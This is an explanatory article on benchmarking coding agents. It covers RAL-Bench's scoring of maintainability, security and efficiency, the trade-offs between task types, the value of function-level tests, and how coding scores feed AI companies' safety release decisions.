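Benchmark scores track users' opinions of coding agents unevenly. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compares changes in benchmark scores with changes in users' ratings when a coding agent switches models. The two were moderately correlated for the switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 (0.66), but not for the switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 (−0.11). Neither figure is precise, because the comparison included only seven benchmarks.

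### Measuring quality automatically

Maintainers' time is expensive, so some researchers look for automatic measures of quality. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, introduced RAL-Bench in February. It asks a model to write a complete application from a short description and a list of the modules it should contain. The 38 tasks come from real Python projects. Besides checking what the application does, RAL-Bench scores five other qualities, mostly by comparison with the original project:

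| Quality | Weight | How RAL-Bench measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 36% | An index of how complex the code is |
| Security | 24% | Number of high-risk findings from an automatic scan |
| Robustness | 16% | Share of tests with invalid or unusual inputs that pass |
| Efficiency | 12% | Running time |
| Resource use | 12% | Memory and processor use |

None of the 16 models passed more than 45% of the functional tests on average. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 43.9%. The average for the other qualities was about 50%, but that figure is easy to misread. If $g$ is the maintainability index of the generated code and $b$ is that of the original, the maintainability score is

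$$M = \frac{g/b}{1+g/b}$$

Code exactly as maintainable as the original scores 0.5. An application that matched the original on all five qualities would score 82% (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64).

The individual measures are crude. The security score depends only on how many risky passages the scan finds, so a short program that does very little can get full marks. This may be why GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 97% for security and Gemini 3 Pro scored 77%, although Gemini's applications passed far more functional tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo also led on the five qualities combined, 55% to 51%. The efficiency and resource use scores, by contrast, fall to zero if the program fails the tests used to measure them, so they partly measure correctness again.

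The 45% ceiling is also uncertain. Pan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to test whether wording mattered, and GPT-5.2's functional score rose from 41.8% to 49.7% with a clearer version and to 49.2% with a paraphrase. They call the differences small, but the increase is larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and several of the models below it. Each application has only about 11 functional tests, even though one of the originals, the syntax highlighter Pygments, has almost 110,000 lines. The models also had to write everything in one pass without running it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's agents would do.

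RAL-Bench shows that models with similar functional scores can score differently on other qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o both passed between 27% and 28% of the functional tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35% on the other qualities and GPT-4o scored 58%. Given how those qualities are measured, it would take a human review to establish whether GPT-4o's code was better.

### Choosing a kind of task

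Each way of making tasks has advantages that the others lack.

| | Single function | Merged pull request | Removed feature | Newly written change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low, as there is no project to fit into | High for the code, lower for the rewritten request | Mixed, with real code around an artificial gap | Fairly high, if the author knows what the project needs |
| Fairness | Easiest to check, though HumanEval had faulty reference solutions | Weak, because developers wrote the tests for one particular solution | Better when the document states the interface | Potentially the best, since the author can change the request and the tests together |
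| Cost | Low to build and to run | Moderate to build, high to run | Low to build, high to run | Very high to build (over 40 hours per task for FrontierCode), high to run |
| Freshness | Poor for public sets, but new tasks are cheap | Solutions usually public, but new pull requests keep arriving | Solutions in earlier releases | Best, as long as the solution stays private |
| Reproducibility | High, with many cheap repeats | Moderate, because agents' results vary and old software is hard to install | Moderate, with easier installation | Moderate for public tasks, low for outsiders when tasks are secret |

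Many pull-request tasks are unfair, so OpenAI, after its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. But these benchmarks are small because they are expensive to make, and a small benchmark can't separate models of similar ability.

A practical compromise is to track progress on a large set of extracted tasks and use a small set of new ones to check whether the gains are real. If a model improves by 15 points on public pull requests but not on unpublished tasks of similar size, memorised or retrieved answers are a likely explanation.

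### Why function-level tests are still useful

Function-level tests are still worth running, mainly because they are easy to repeat. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that generating 10 to 20 independent solutions is fast and inexpensive for a short problem but not for a repository task. The prompts for all 164 HumanEval problems total about 100,000 characters, while one run of FeatureBench with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code takes about 1.5 billion input tokens. A developer who wants to test a model every few hours during training can realistically use only the short problems.

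Short tasks also make failures easier to interpret. If an agent fails to add CSV export, it could have missed the right file, misunderstood a helper function, run into a problem with the scaffold, reached a step limit or written faulty code. The scaffold and the project can't explain a model's failure to write a single function such as `common`. A drop in function-level scores after a change in training is therefore a clear warning, even if a high score is little evidence that a model can do feature work.

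HumanEval is now too easy to distinguish between leading models, but it can still distinguish between small ones, such as those that run on a phone. Harder collections of contest problems can do this for larger models.

### Scores in safety decisions

AI companies also use coding scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI uses evaluation results to help make decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for identifying dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. The capabilities it tracks include AI self-improvement. A model that can carry out long software projects could help build its successors, so a benchmark of feature development is relevant evidence. OpenAI warns that faulty evaluations can distort the case for a model's safety.

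For this purpose, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high, because a company might release a capable model without the safeguards it needs. Overly strict tests, short time limits and weak scaffolds lower scores. Leaked answers and low-coverage tests raise them, which could lead a company to restrict a model unnecessarily or believe that its research is progressing faster than it is.

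The maintainers' standard is also less suitable for safety evaluation. A software team has good reason to discount a working patch that ignores the project's conventions, because the team will have to maintain it, but code that breaks into a computer or speeds up an AI experiment only has to work. A safety evaluator should therefore give more weight to what an agent can get working with the best available tools and several attempts, even if no maintainer would accept the code.
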